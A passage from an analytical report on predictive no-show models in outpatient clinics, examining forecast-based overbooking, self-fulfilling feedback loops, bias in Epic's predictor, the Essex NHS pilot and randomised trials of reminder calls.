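The most useful estimate comes from *Effects of Rescheduling on Patient No-Show Behavior in Outpatient Clinics*, which separates new patients from returning ones. Cutting the lead time by a week lowered new patients' no-show rate by 1.3 percentage points, but the effect for follow-up patients was small and not statistically significant. At that rate, booking a new patient 20 days earlier would lower the no-show rate by nearly four points, about half the drop that Green and Savin's MRI curve gives for a cut from 30 days to 10. An earlier date might have made Ruth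 more likely to come in March, but it would have done little for her attendance at the June follow-up, which is the visit a bad first experience affects.

The same study found that rescheduling an appointment matters more than its lead time. When the clinic rescheduled a follow-up patient, her chance of not coming rose by 6.2 points, but when she asked for the change herself, it fell by 10.9. Part of that fall may be selection, since a patient who calls to move an appointment probably means to keep it. The rise suggests that if a clinic overbooks a session and has to move some patients to another day, it may cause no-shows even if nobody waits longer in the clinic.

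Lead time can also be misleading because patients decide twice, first whether to accept a date and then whether to turn up, as Osadchiy and KC point out in *Are Patients Patient?* (2017). Someone who books an appointment two months away is probably willing to wait, and people who are willing to wait are more likely to come. The researchers estimated each patient's willingness to wait and found that long lead times raised no-shows most among the least willing. If those patients decline distant dates, a longer queue can sometimes reduce a clinic's no-show rate. Double-booking may have the opposite effect by freeing up early dates, which attract impatient patients who would not otherwise have booked. The clinic's no-show rate could then rise even though each patient had become more likely to attend.

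This may be one reason raw figures disagree. *Evaluation of Patient No-Shows in a Tertiary Hospital* covers 1.25 million appointments at a Korean hospital, where the no-show rate was highest for lead times under eight days, at 8.1% against 6.1% overall. The mix of appointments could also explain the higher rate, since patients there missed 30% of examinations but under 5% of consultations. In the Texas study, patients with three to six months between visits had 46% lower odds of missing the second visit than patients with two weeks or less. The researchers suggest that frequent visits strain the budgets of people on low incomes.

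Surveying patients does not settle the question either. Zykienė and Kalibatas (2022), in *Evaluating the reasons for nonattendance to outpatient consultations*, telephoned people who had missed an appointment at a Lithuanian hospital, and only 12 of the 389 respondents blamed the long wait for an appointment. They conclude that lead time is not an important aspect of non-attendance, partly because most of the missed appointments had lead times of 6 to 17 days. But they counted only missed appointments, and if most kept appointments also had lead times of 6 to 17 days, the pattern would not show whether lead time affects attendance.

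### Other reasons why waits and no-shows go together

A confounder affects both the wait and later attendance, and so can create an association between them when neither affects the other. Illness is one, and it can raise or lower attendance. Worsened health was the most common reason for missing an appointment in Lithuania, given by 25% of respondents. But sick patients also have the most to gain from coming. One patient interviewed for *Using a human-centered, mixed methods approach to understand the patient waiting experience* said that only leg pain made the wait worth it. *The Cost of Long Wait Times* (Gritters, 2017) describes a man who accepted a wait of over three and a half hours for his neurosurgeon because only three surgeons within 200 miles could do the emergency operation that had caused the delay. If the longest waits are for specialists whom patients can't do without, waiting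 will look harmless in the records. Camacho and colleagues list general health, wages and travel time among the confounders they could not measure.

Poverty would usually make a worse visit appear to lower later attendance more than it does. A patient who has to take two buses is more likely to arrive late, lose her place and wait, and she is also more likely to miss her next appointment, however long she waited at this one. In Texas, patients living 40 miles or more from the clinic had 21% higher odds of missing an appointment than those living within five miles.

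Busy clinics create a similar problem. Gritters reports on data from athenahealth, a supplier of practice software, in which patients of the more productive clinicians tended to wait longer and felt rushed. Such busy clinics probably also have long lead times. Their patients might miss more appointments because of the lead times, the rushed visits or the waits, and a comparison with quiet clinics could not separate these causes.

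At a clinic that already overbooks by forecast, the most serious confounder is the forecast itself. In the five-patient session, suppose that waiting has no effect on later attendance, so a and b always have a 10% chance of missing an appointment and c, d and e always have a 40% chance. The patients who wait half an hour are mostly c, d and e, so patients who had waited would miss about 32% of their next appointments, and those who hadn't would miss about 23%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of nine points, almost exactly the effect assumed for Ruth, even though waiting had no effect. To avoid this error, the researcher would have to compare patients who had the same forecast but different waits.

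### How large the effect could be

An effect of ten points for a 30-minute wait is probably near the top of the plausible range, since patients would have to act on their annoyance about as fully as the North Carolina patients said they would. If the effect grows steadily with the wait, the donor results give about seven points for 30 minutes, but patients have more reason than donors to come back, and some of those who don't will cancel or go elsewhere instead of missing an appointment. The donor results are also consistent with almost no effect among women, who made up 64% of the Texas patients. About three points seems a reasonable guess, with perhaps one more if the visit was also cut by ten minutes.

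If a half-hour wait raises a patient's later no-show risk by three points, the feedback loop in the five-patient session is even weaker than estimated earlier. Retraining would widen the 30-point gap between the forecasts for the likelier no-shows and those for the other patients to less than 31 points, instead of about 32. If the clinic were so overbooked that every high-risk patient waited half an hour and nobody else waited, the gap would grow to 33 points, or to 40 if the ten-point figure were right.

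Repeated long waits could do more damage than these calculations suggest. The calculations assume that each long wait adds the same effect, but nearly twice as many people in NRC Health's survey said they would leave over consistently long waits as over a single one. A clinic that double-books by forecast tends to pick the same patients repeatedly. Craig and colleagues' donors had at most a few waits in a year, and the timing of those waits was unrelated to how often they had donated before, so their records can't show what happens to someone who gets the worst slot every time.

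## Clinics that have overbooked by forecast: what was measured

Clinics that already overbook by forecast are the obvious place to look for the loop, because they may give the same patients shared slots again and again. Most published accounts of these clinics focus on whether overbooking fills empty slots, where the results are fairly good, and contain much less about the patients who shared the slots.

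### Los Angeles and Boston

At a Veterans Affairs endoscopy clinic in Los Angeles, patients missed between 19% and 38% of appointments per quarter, counting cancellations made too late for the clinic to refill the slot. For *Preventing Patient Absenteeism*, researchers fitted a model to the records of 1,392 patients and forecast attendance at 1,426 new appointments over 18 weeks in 2013. The clinic left an average of 6.18 slots a day unused. The researchers projected that predictive overbooking would have cut this to 0.51 and raised the clinic's use of capacity from 62% to 97%.

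The clinic did not book any extra patients, because too few were available at short notice. The projection can be reproduced from the paper's counts. Patients kept 888 of the 1,426 appointments, and the model flagged 494 as likely no-shows. If the clinic had added one patient for each flagged appointment and every added patient had come, it would have seen 1,382 patients, which is 97% of 1,426. Some of the added patients would have missed their appointments, so 97% is too high. Patients also kept 177 of the flagged appointments, about two a day, and each time the clinic would have had two patients for one slot if the added patient also came. It could have seen many of the extra patients during the 221 unflagged appointments that patients missed, but those gaps would not always have come at the right time of day.

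Compared with a flat overbooking rate, the forecasts would mainly have made the days more even. A flat rate of 34% would have left 0.63 slots a day unused, almost as few as with the forecasts, but the researchers picked that rate with hindsight. A flat rate would also have produced more days that were far too full or too empty. At 38%, more than a tenth of days would have gone over capacity by at least four patients, and an endoscopy clinic can hardly send home somebody who has already taken a bowel preparation.

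*Success of Automated Algorithmic Scheduling in an Outpatient Setting* (2014) describes a randomised trial of forecast-based overbooking at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The researchers assigned 519 half-day sessions of 13 dermatologists either to the usual booking rules or to Smart-Booking, software that showed schedulers which slots to double-book. The software forecast no-shows from age, insurance, lead time and attendance history, with an AUC of 0.71, and it accounted for each doctor's working habits. Smart-Booked sessions had on average 0.42 more patients than those booked by the usual rules (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.75). The abstract misprints this as 4.2.

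The gain was small partly because schedulers double-booked in both arms. It depends on excluding a fourteenth doctor, for whom the researchers had set up the software incorrectly. With that doctor included, the difference falls to 0.27 patients and the confidence interval includes zero. Still, the researchers estimated that the department could see 1,300 more patients a year, on top of about 50,100 visits. The increase equals six or seven working days of visits. New patients were waiting 55 days for an appointment, so if demand had stayed the same, a year of Smart-Booking might have shortened the wait by about nine days.

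The doctors rated how busy they felt after 92% of the sessions, and the ratings were similar in both arms. The researchers compared only arrivals and these ratings, and did not record how long patients waited. Because they had randomised the sessions, they could also have checked whether patients from Smart-Booked sessions missed more of their later appointments, and the patients' forecasts could not have explained a difference. But the arms differed by less than half a patient per session, so any effect on later attendance would probably have been too small to find.

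East Carolina University's student clinic is a better example of overbooking that increased access. In *Overbooking Increases Patient Access at East Carolina University's Student Health Services Clinic*, Kros, Dellana and West (2009) estimated that no-shows cost the clinic more than $400,000 a year. Their overbooking model included the cost of staff burnout on days when too many patients came, and it convinced several doubtful staff members that overbooking was worthwhile. The clinic then began overbooking and credited the change with saving $95,000 a semester, which over two semesters is nearly half the estimated annual loss. The saving is the clinic's own estimate and doesn't measure how patients fared on the busiest days.

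### Naples and New Orleans

Only one of these systems has published figures for patients' in-clinic waits. Parente, Salvatore and colleagues (2018), in *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center*, studied the MRI ward of a large outpatient centre in southern Italy during the first half of 2015. Two days ahead, software multiplied a deliberately low estimate of each patient's no-show probability by the length of the scan, then added up these minutes until they reached the length of a whole scan. With 30-minute scans and forecasts of 15%, for example, each booking contributes 4.5 minutes, so seven bookings make room for one extra patient. The software put the extra slot next to the patient with the highest no-show forecast, and the first person to ask for it got it.

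On the 112 days with overbooking, the ward earned 15.4% more per hour than on the 62 days without it. Waiting time was 6.2 minutes longer, idle time 9.1 minutes shorter and overtime 10 minutes longer, but none of these three differences was statistically significant. The data are too noisy to support Parente and colleagues' conclusion that overbooking had little effect on patients. The test statistic for waiting time was 0.34, which implies a standard error of about 18 minutes, so the true change could be anything from 30 minutes less to 42 minutes more. They also report the increase as 3.66%, which implies a starting point of about 170 minutes. That seems too long for one patient's average wait and may be some kind of total.

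The centre did not choose the overbooked days at random. If those days were busier, hourly revenue would have been higher even without overbooking. An average wait over all patients also can't show how long the patients booked next to the extra slots waited.

The centre's five scanners probably made overbooking easier on patients. In a simulation of the same rule, overbooking added 6.7 minutes to the wait with one scanner and 2.7 minutes with five, because the next patient could use whichever scanner was free. A patient who has come to see a particular doctor has to wait for that doctor.

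The St. Thomas Community Health Center, a safety-net provider in New Orleans, had a no-show rate of about 25%. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (Peng, 2023) describes the dashboard that the company Streamline Data Science built for the center. The dashboard adds up the no-show forecasts for each clinician's patients in each hour. Four patients with a 25% forecast make one expected no-show, so the clinician may decide to add a fifth. If the fifth patient has the same forecast, all five will show up in about 24% of such hours.

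This design doesn't tie the extra patient to one flagged person, so anyone booked later in the hour can be delayed. But the dashboard colours an hour red when the forecast exceeds two no-shows, and those hours contain the patients with the highest no-show forecasts, so these patients are still the most likely to get a crowded session.

Before the pilot began in May 2022, the clinics overbooked one or two appointments a day. The number jumped to 4.5 and passed ten by October. The share of clinicians' time in use rose from 67–73% to 72–76%. Peng warns that these measures were already rising before the pilot and that the season may have contributed. The pilot did not use the full machine-learning model, so its results can't show what better forecasts would add.

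Streamline froze the full model after training it, which rules out the repeated retraining in the theory of performative prediction. Freezing does not remove the fourth link, however, because a frozen model can still take past attendance as an input.

### Epic's no-show model and its critics

Epic's predictor has reached far more clinics than any of these systems. In January 2020, Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina of the University of California, San Francisco, criticised it in Health Affairs. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the model they examined used ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and they feared that overbooking on its forecasts would divert care from people who were already marginalised. Among other examples, they described a patient with obesity who struggles to move around, arrives on time and finds somebody else booked into the same slot. They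 rebuilt the model without personal characteristics but concluded that this was not enough, because past no-shows can reflect a job that gives no time off.

The San Francisco team was warning of a risk, since it used its revised model only to help patients, but later accounts made the warning sound more like a finding. Hoffman and Podgurski (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination in Health Care*, wrote that poorer patients who kept their appointments were more likely to find a second patient booked into their slot and to get rushed care. The Regulatory Review also described a cycle of further missed visits, though it called the double-booking "alleged".

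Hoffman and Podgurski argue that such effects may violate US civil rights law even if nobody intends them. They want Congress to let patients sue over unintentional discrimination, which the current statutes don't allow. A patient who sued would need evidence that one group got worse slots than another, which clinics do not routinely publish.

Mason (2023) reports in *No-show Prediction Model Performance Among People With HIV* that Epic removed race and sex from the second version of its model over concerns about marginalised groups. The University of Chicago's hospital began using this version in January 2022. The model's 22 inputs still included the patient's past no-show rate, past cancellations, emergency visits and postcode. Blalock and colleagues gave a different list for San Francisco, which included insurance type and marital status, so hospitals may not all run the same version.

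Removing race and sex may also make the forecasts less accurate. Epic reported an AUC of 0.71 to 0.81 for the second version, but at the Chicago hospital's HIV clinic it was only 0.63. Mason built an alternative model with race, sex and HIV test results that had an AUC of 0.78. People with HIV who miss appointments are more likely to die, so a clinic that wants to phone the patients most likely to miss theirs has good reason to prefer the more accurate model. If the clinic used that model for double-booking instead, the extra accuracy would place the sickest patients in shared slots more reliably.

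Epic trained the second version on 600,000 appointments from February to October 2020, at two organisations it did not name. Those months include the start of the pandemic, when attendance was unusual. If either organisation was already double-booking by the first version's forecasts, the second version also learned from attendance that the first had influenced. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

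Taking race out of the inputs does not make forecasts equal across races. In Epic's *Patient portal use associated with 21 million fewer visit no shows*, which covers about 1.7 billion appointments, Black patients missed 11.1% of appointments and white patients 5.6%. A gap that large in attendance history is enough to produce the unequal waits that Samorani and colleagues computed, even without race as an input. Criticism has continued, including in Pemberton's 2026 conceptual analysis, *Bias in AI in Epic Electronic Medical Records*.

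Health-record software now commonly includes no-show forecasts, though nobody seems to have counted how many clinics use them to overbook. At least some suppliers present them mainly as a way to decide which patients to contact. Azara Healthcare's *Predicting Patient No Shows* (2026) tells clinics not to "overbook blindly" and describes a model that excludes race, ethnicity and postcode. *This FQHC slashed its patient no-show rate with AI in 3 months*, from Healthcare IT News, describes a community health centre that sent extra messages to some high-risk patients and adjusted its workload templates for each clinician's no-show rate. The template change is closer to flat overbooking than to predictive overbooking.

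Azara's model can't yet account for staff outreach or reminders, so a clinic that phones high-risk patients could fall into the cycle in which successful calls lower a patient's forecast no-show risk and the clinic therefore stops calling.

### The NHS pilot in Essex

Mid and South Essex NHS Foundation Trust, which serves 1.2 million people in England, has tested Deep Medical's software. Patients there missed 8% of appointments on average, according to NHS England's *NHS pilots artificial intelligence software to cut missed hospital appointments* (2023). The software uses its forecasts to offer patients more convenient times, such as an evening slot for someone who can't leave work, which should make a high no-show forecast self-negating. It also uses them to arrange back-up bookings, which pharmaphorum's *NHS will expand use of waiting list-busting AI after pilot* describes as additional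 patients on a doctor's list for the day. This second use is predictive overbooking.

NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024) reports that missed appointments at one trust fell by 30% in six months, that the software prevented 377 missed appointments, and that the trust saw 1,910 additional patients. These figures are hard to reconcile. If 377 was 30% of the expected no-shows, about 880 still happened. Even if the 1,910 include the 377, and back-up patients filled all 880 empty slots, about 650 additional patients are unaccounted for. The software also predicts short-notice cancellations, so some of these patients probably took cancelled slots. Others may have been the second patient to come for a double-booked slot.

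The trust has since extended the software to all its clinics. Clinical Services Journal's *AI partnership targeting non-attendance forecasted to save trust £28m annually* forecasts 100,000 to 150,000 extra patients a year, at least 26 times the pilot's rate. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Deep Medical* describes the pilot as "independently assessed" and forecasts that back-up patients will fill 110,000 slots that no-shows now waste.

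Filling that many slots would take a lot of double-booking when only 8% of patients fail to come. If only about a fifth of the flagged patients failed to come, as at the joint-replacement clinics that Alananzeh and colleagues studied, the Essex trust would need about five back-up bookings for each wasted slot it filled. In the other four slots, both patients would usually come. Better forecasts would make this less common, as would back-up patients who agree to come only if a slot opens.

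The burden would probably fall more heavily on poorer patients. Q Exchange's *Missed Appointments* (2024), a proposal from a team including staff of the trust and Deep Medical, reports no-show rates 48% higher in the most deprived areas. The team wanted to improve how AI is used to reduce inequalities, but the published pilot results are not broken down by deprivation.

In 2024 NHS England announced that ten more trusts would adopt the software, and Deep Medical is listed in the Digital Marketplace, the UK government's purchasing catalogue. Neither NHS England nor the company appears to have published results from those ten trusts. England's no-show rate is now one percentage point lower than in the figures published with the announcement, but only because the NHS booked more appointments, and patients still miss about 8 million a year.

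### What each system recorded

The table gives the published answers to four questions about each system.

| System | Were flagged patients' waits recorded? | Was their later attendance followed? | Results by race, income or disability? | Was the model retrained on data from its own use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles endoscopy clinic | No, as it booked no extra patients | No | No | No |
| Boston dermatology trial | No, only doctors' workload | No | No | No |
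| Italian MRI centre | Only waits for all patients together | No | No | No, it used a model of 2012–2014 bookings |
| New Orleans clinics | None published | None published | None published | No, Streamline froze the model |
| Epic's predictor | None published | None published | Accuracy of forecasts only | Unknown |
| Essex NHS trust | None published | None published | None published | Unknown |

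Most of these evaluations were also too short to detect the loop. The Los Angeles evaluation covered 18 weeks of forecasts, the Boston trial ran for four months, and the Italian, New Orleans and Essex results cover about six months each. The loop takes at least three bookings to complete, and many patients with a follow-up every three to six months would not have had three bookings in that time.

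Several of the results come from comparing a clinic before and after it changed its scheduling. In New Orleans, overbooking jumped from one or two appointments a day to 4.5 as the pilot began, so the pilot was almost certainly the cause. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the pilot increased the use of clinicians' time, which had started rising gradually before the pilot. The 9% fall in no-shows at the 12 clinics with the San Francisco researchers' help-only model is also a comparison with the year before, so it is similarly weak evidence that the model caused the fall.

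A before-and-after comparison can even show the overall no-show rate falling while the loop raises the rate among double-booked patients. Suppose a fifth of a clinic's patients have high forecasts and miss 30% of their appointments, while the rest miss 10%, for an overall rate of 14%. The clinic starts to double-book the patients with high forecasts. The shorter queue for appointments lowers everyone's no-show rate by two points, but long waits at the clinic raise the rate of the double-booked patients by three. They now miss 31% and the rest miss 8%, so the overall rate falls to 12.6%.

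The manager would see an improvement. Splitting the figures by forecast would show a one-point rise among the double-booked patients, a third of the harm the waits did. To measure the full three-point effect, the clinic would have to compare these patients with others who had the same forecasts and the same shorter queue but were not double-booked.

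## Randomised trials: forecasts used to offer help

The Boston hospital that tested forecast-based double-booking in dermatology also used forecasts to decide which primary care patients to phone. In 2013 the primary care clinic split 2,247 patients whose no-show forecast was at least 15% into two groups by the last digit of their record numbers, which is nearly as good as a random draw. Both groups got the usual automated reminder. A week before the appointment, staff also tried to phone one group, and asked those they reached to plan the day around the visit.

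Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, reports that the group that received phone calls missed 22.8% of appointments and the other group 29.2%, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.8). The two groups had similar forecasts, so the calls almost certainly caused the difference, and the forecasts were self-negating when used in this way.

Some patients who would have missed their appointments cancelled or rescheduled instead of attending. Attendance rose only from 51.9% to 54.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A timely cancellation still weakens the self-fulfilling loop, because it doesn't raise the patient's next no-show forecast.

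### Calls, texts and navigators

Between January and September 2022, MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland, tested phone calls to internal medicine patients whose forecast chance of missing their appointment was at least 15%. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), schedulers offered transport or a telehealth visit to patients who mentioned an obstacle. Valero-Bover, González and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing non-attendance in outpatient appointments*, tested calls at the skin and lung clinics of a hospital in Badalona, Spain, where the comparison group got no reminder.

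Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system, sent a second text message to patients at high risk of missing a visit. Coley (2022), in *Predicting and preventing missed clinic visits*, explains that the managers did not want to charge for missed visits or to overbook, which can be stressful for patients and staff. They used Epic's predictor, which had an AUC of only 0.67 there. A mediocre predictor does less harm here than in double-booking, because a wrongly flagged patient gets an unnecessary text message instead of a crowded slot.

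The most personal help was in a trial at a US hospital's cancer clinics, included in the systematic review *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* (Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, 2023). A patient navigator, a trained staff member who helps patients with practical problems, phoned each patient in the top fifth of forecast no-show risk up to twice. The newest large trial is reported in *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Over four weeks in 2024, Penn Medicine added an automated call to its usual texts. Patients could use the call to confirm, cancel or reschedule.

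| Trial | Size | Extra help | No-show rate with and without it | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, primary care | 2,247 patients | Staff call | 22.8%, 29.2% | 6.4 points (3.0 to 9.8) |
| Cleveland | 5,840 patients | Staff call, with transport or telehealth if needed | 33%, 36% | 3 points (0.6 to 5.4) |
| Badalona, skin clinic | 805 patients | Staff call | 13.3%, 27.0% | 13.7 points (8.2 to 19.1) |
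| Badalona, lung clinic | 303 patients | Staff call | 15.1%, 24.8% | 9.8 points (0.9 to 18.7) |
| Washington, primary care | 125,076 visits | Second text | Not given | 7% of no-shows (4% to 11%) |
| Washington, mental health | 33,593 visits | Second text | Not given | 11% of no-shows (7% to 14%) |
| US cancer clinics | 4,425 appointments | Navigator | 7.2%, 13.1% | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.1) |
| Zurich, MRI | 734 appointments | Staff call | 21.9%, 22.0% | 0.1 points (−6.1 to 6.2) |
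| Penn Medicine | 59,994 patients | Automated call | 9.6%, 11.3% | 1.7 points (1.2 to 2.2) |

The intervals for Cleveland, Badalona, Zurich and Penn Medicine are approximate, calculated from the published rates with a standard formula. The Penn Medicine calculation assumes two groups of equal size.

The trials' results differ partly because they compared the extra help with different things. The Badalona trial compared calls with no contact, while the Penn Medicine trial added calls to text messages that had probably already reached the patients who were easiest to remind.

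### People who answer the phone

In the Zurich trial, McMahon and colleagues phoned 274 patients and reached 158. Those they reached missed 18.4% of their appointments, compared with 26.7% for patients who didn't pick up. The calls had no overall effect, but a hospital without a control group might have attributed the difference to its calls.

The control group missed 22.0% of appointments. If an unanswered call changes nothing, the patients who answered would have missed about 18.5% without a call, almost exactly what they did miss. People who answered the phone were apparently just more likely to come anyway. By the same calculation, the patients whom staff reached at Badalona's skin clinic would have missed about 26% of appointments without a call, but they missed 6%.

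The Zurich caller had no script and tried each number once, while the Badalona staff tried up to three times. The Zurich predictor was also out of date. Its most informative input was a missing reason for the appointment, and the share of appointments without a reason had fallen from about 14% to between 5% and 6%. But with 734 appointments, the Zurich trial was too small to rule out a benefit of six percentage points, about the size of Boston's. McMahon and colleagues suggest predicting who will respond to help as well as who will miss the appointment.

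### Gaps between groups

The Cleveland trial has the clearest result by race. Flagel gives a no-show rate of 36% for Black patients in the group that schedulers phoned, six points lower than the 42% for Black patients in the other group. The reduction for all patients was three points, so other patients must have had a smaller reduction on average, and the racial gap narrowed. Case Western Reserve University describes the result as a 36% reduction, but 36% is the rate after the calls, and the relative reduction was about 14%. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, said that minority patients were more likely to pick up the phone, and that many had poor internet access, which limited their access to online reminders.

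At Penn Medicine, the automated calls raised the share of completed appointments most among Black patients, which reduced an existing gap. In Washington, the second text worked about equally well regardless of the patient's age, sex, race or co-payment. An equal relative reduction still narrows a gap slightly, because 7% of a high no-show rate is more than 7% of a low one. The Boston primary care, Badalona and Zurich trials published no results by race or income.

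The navigator may have widened some gaps between patient groups. Oikonomidi and colleagues report that the effect was significant for English speakers and for patients with commercial insurance or Medicare (US public insurance mainly for older people), but not for speakers of other languages, patients on Medicaid or those paying for themselves. It was significant for white and African American patients but not for Hispanic or Asian patients. The groups without a significant effect may have been too small to show one of the same size, so the results raise a concern about widening gaps but don't establish it.

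### Weaker evidence

*Nudging Patient Choice* describes a field experiment at a specialty clinic that added one line to its text reminders, telling patients that the wait for the next available appointment might be long. No-shows fell by 28.6%. The researchers estimated this using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among patients who got the new message with the change among patients who didn't. This method is weaker than random assignment because it assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the new message.

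The message worked better on patients who were less familiar with the provider and for providers in high demand. A laboratory experiment suggested that it worked by making the consequences of missing the appointment seem worse. The effect on unfamiliar patients could help break the self-fulfilling loop, since a single no-show raises their predicted risk the most. But a clinic that overbooks to shorten its backlog would gradually lose the long wait that makes the message credible.

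*Real-Time Analytics and AI for Managing No-Show Appointments in Primary Health Care* (AlSerkal, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger fall. Public clinics in the United Arab Emirates introduced a dashboard that flagged likely no-shows, and coordinators contacted those patients. The no-show rate fell from 20.8% of 67,429 appointments in July to September 2022 to 10.3% of 67,964 in November to January (odds ratio 0.43, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.45).

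The narrow interval reflects the number of appointments and does not rule out other causes. There was no control group, the first period was in summer and the second in winter, and the researchers could not count the coordinators' calls. The size of the fall is also a reason for doubt. The dashboard flagged only patients with a forecast of at least 70%. If contacting them halved their no-shows, as the calls did in Badalona's skin clinic, almost every no-show in the country's public clinics would have had to come from that group to produce such a fall. Flagel adds that four of the eight researchers worked for the vendor.

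Total time from check-in to check-out also fell by 5.7 minutes, which the study reports as a fall in patients' waits. The combined wait for a nurse and a doctor fell by 2.5 minutes.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results from calls to high-risk patients at an English NHS trust in 2024. In the first phase, no-show rates fell significantly in three of nine services, all of which were also running other schemes to improve attendance. In the second phase, rates fell significantly in one of four services. Staff phoned between 3% and 39% of eligible patients, depending on the service. Many staff were unsure whom to call or how often, or found the software hard to use.

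### A model undone by its own success

The randomised trials directly show one part of performative prediction, that the distribution of outcomes changes when a clinic starts to act on its predictor. Patients with similar forecasts attended at different rates depending on what the clinic did with the forecast. Records collected after a clinic starts offering help therefore understate how many patients would have missed appointments without it. The theory's simple model represented this effect with a coefficient of −0.25.

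In this way, successful calls can lead a clinic to stop calling, as in the earlier example of forecasts that never settle. Suppose a group of similar patients would miss 30% of their visits without calls and 20% with them, and the clinic phones everyone with a forecast above 25%. A model trained only on the visits with calls would forecast a 20% risk, so the calls would stop.

Most clinics would train on several years of records, which delays the mistake. If this clinic retrains each year on the last three years, the forecast is 26.7% after the first year of calls and 23.3% after the second. The calls then stop, and the patients miss 30% again. After another year the forecast is still 23.3%, because two of the three years in the records include calls. It returns to 26.7% a year later, so the patients go without calls for two years. A manager investigating the new no-shows might not suspect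 the model, because it had been retrained on schedule.

Flagel warns of the same error in clinical models that take a patient's predicted attendance as an input. More effective outreach weakens the link in the records between a high no-show score and a bad outcome, so after ordinary retraining the model would give the score little weight.

MetroHealth's clinic kept making calls after the trial. If it retrained its model on the results without recording who got a call, the no-show forecasts could end up about six percentage points too low for Black patients and less than three points too low for other patients. The clinic might then withdraw calls from Black patients first, although the calls had improved their attendance the most.

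### What outreach costs

The benefit per call is small. The Boston result implies one fewer no-show for every 16 patients assigned to a call, and the Cleveland result one for every 33. If each patient takes five minutes of a receptionist's time, preventing one no-show takes about 80 minutes in Boston and 165 in Cleveland. Oikonomidi and colleagues found little evidence on whether such calls are cost-effective. The Boston calls made no significant difference to the value of services per patient, while the navigator brought in an average net income of $5,000 a month. Penn Medicine needed about 59 automated calls to prevent one no-show, but each call costs very little.

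Forecasts keep these costs down by limiting who gets the extra help. The best evidence comes from *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders* (2018), a trial with 54,066 patients of Kaiser Permanente Colorado. Patients who got two automated reminders missed 4.4% of visits, compared with 5.3% and 5.8% in the two groups that got one. The researchers then sorted the patients by risk, using a predictor fitted to the trial's own data. In the highest-risk quarter, 25 patients had to get the second reminder to prevent one missed visit. In the other three quarters, the number was 1,328. Sending the second reminder only to the highest-risk quarter would keep about 95% of its benefit with a quarter of the extra messages.

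However, Oikonomidi and colleagues found no trial that compared targeted reminders with reminders for everyone. Texts cost so little that a clinic could send two to every patient without using a predictor. Forecasts are most valuable for help that a clinic can't afford to give everyone, such as patient navigators.

Successful calls can also overload a clinic that already overbooks. In Badalona, the doctors and managers reported afterwards that this had happened, evidently because the schedule had depended on some patients not coming. In the five-patient session, patients d and e both come in 36% of sessions. If calls halved each patient's chance of missing the visit, both would come in 64%, and patient c's expected wait would rise from 10.8 minutes to 19.2. A clinic that starts phoning its likely no-shows has to cut its double-booking at the same time, or the patients it persuades to come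 will get the bad visits.

### Barriers that a reminder leaves in place

Reminders help patients who forgot their appointment or never knew about it. In a Penn Medicine survey of 186 patients who had missed appointments, the most common reason was not knowing about the appointment, given by only 22%. In Colorado, the high-risk patients still missed 20.5% of visits after two reminders. Teo, Niederhausen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Nudges to Reduce Missed Appointments in Primary Care and Mental Health*, tested reworded reminders for US veterans and concluded that cutting no-shows further may take more intensive help. At community health centres in New York, *Nudging New York* found that the strongest predictors of a no-show were how far ahead the visit was booked and whether the patient was seeing their regular provider, neither of which a reminder changes.

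Ruth did not forget her June visit, and a text the day before would not have changed her shift or shortened her bus journey. The calls could help with some obstacles like these, because staff in Cleveland offered transport and telehealth, and staff at the English trust offered transport and interpreters. But the Cleveland trial tested the reminder and the offers together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

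### What no trial has randomised

All these trials measured attendance at the appointment the call or text was about. The self-fulfilling loop runs from one visit to the next, and none of the published results show whether patients who kept one visit because of a call were more likely to keep later ones. The results also don't show that a bad visit lowers later attendance, since people who respond to a phone call may still put up with a long wait.

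Two randomised trials have tested overbooking by forecast. The Boston dermatology trial randomised doctors' sessions. The other enrolled 2,446 patients at a US endoscopy clinic. Staff there offered "fast track" places to patients who would otherwise have waited more than 30 days, instead of double-booking the flagged appointments in the usual way. Patients who accepted could come within two weeks, but they got only a morning or an afternoon rather than a fixed time, and risked an unusually long wait or a postponement if the clinic filled up. African American patients had about twice the odds of accepting that white patients had (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.17). Clinics ran about half an hour longer on overbooked days.

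The fast-track design moved much of the risk of waiting from the flagged patients to volunteers who had something to gain. Neither trial randomised individual high-risk patients to a shared or separate slot, and neither reported whether patients from crowded sessions kept their next appointments.

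## How a clinic could detect and correct the loop

To learn whether double-booking lowers later attendance, a clinic has to compare patients it double-booked with similar patients it didn't. It can't find the loop by checking whether its forecasts are accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always predict social outcomes accurately, however much the forecasts influence them, and showed that such forecasts are often undesirable.

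### What to record

For each appointment, the clinic needs to record the forecast, the slot it gave the patient, whether anyone shared that slot, the in-clinic wait, the length of the visit, and whether the patient booked and kept another appointment. The visit length should be the time the clinician actually spent, because the Texas records gave only scheduled length, which doesn't reflect whether a visit was hurried. It also helps to note any reminder calls and whether the software, the receptionist or the patient chose the slot.

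A predictor that updates its forecasts every day may overwrite the forecast the scheduler saw, so the clinic has to save that forecast and the version of the model that produced it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, argue for logging forecasts this way because estimating a forecast's effect requires a record of it.

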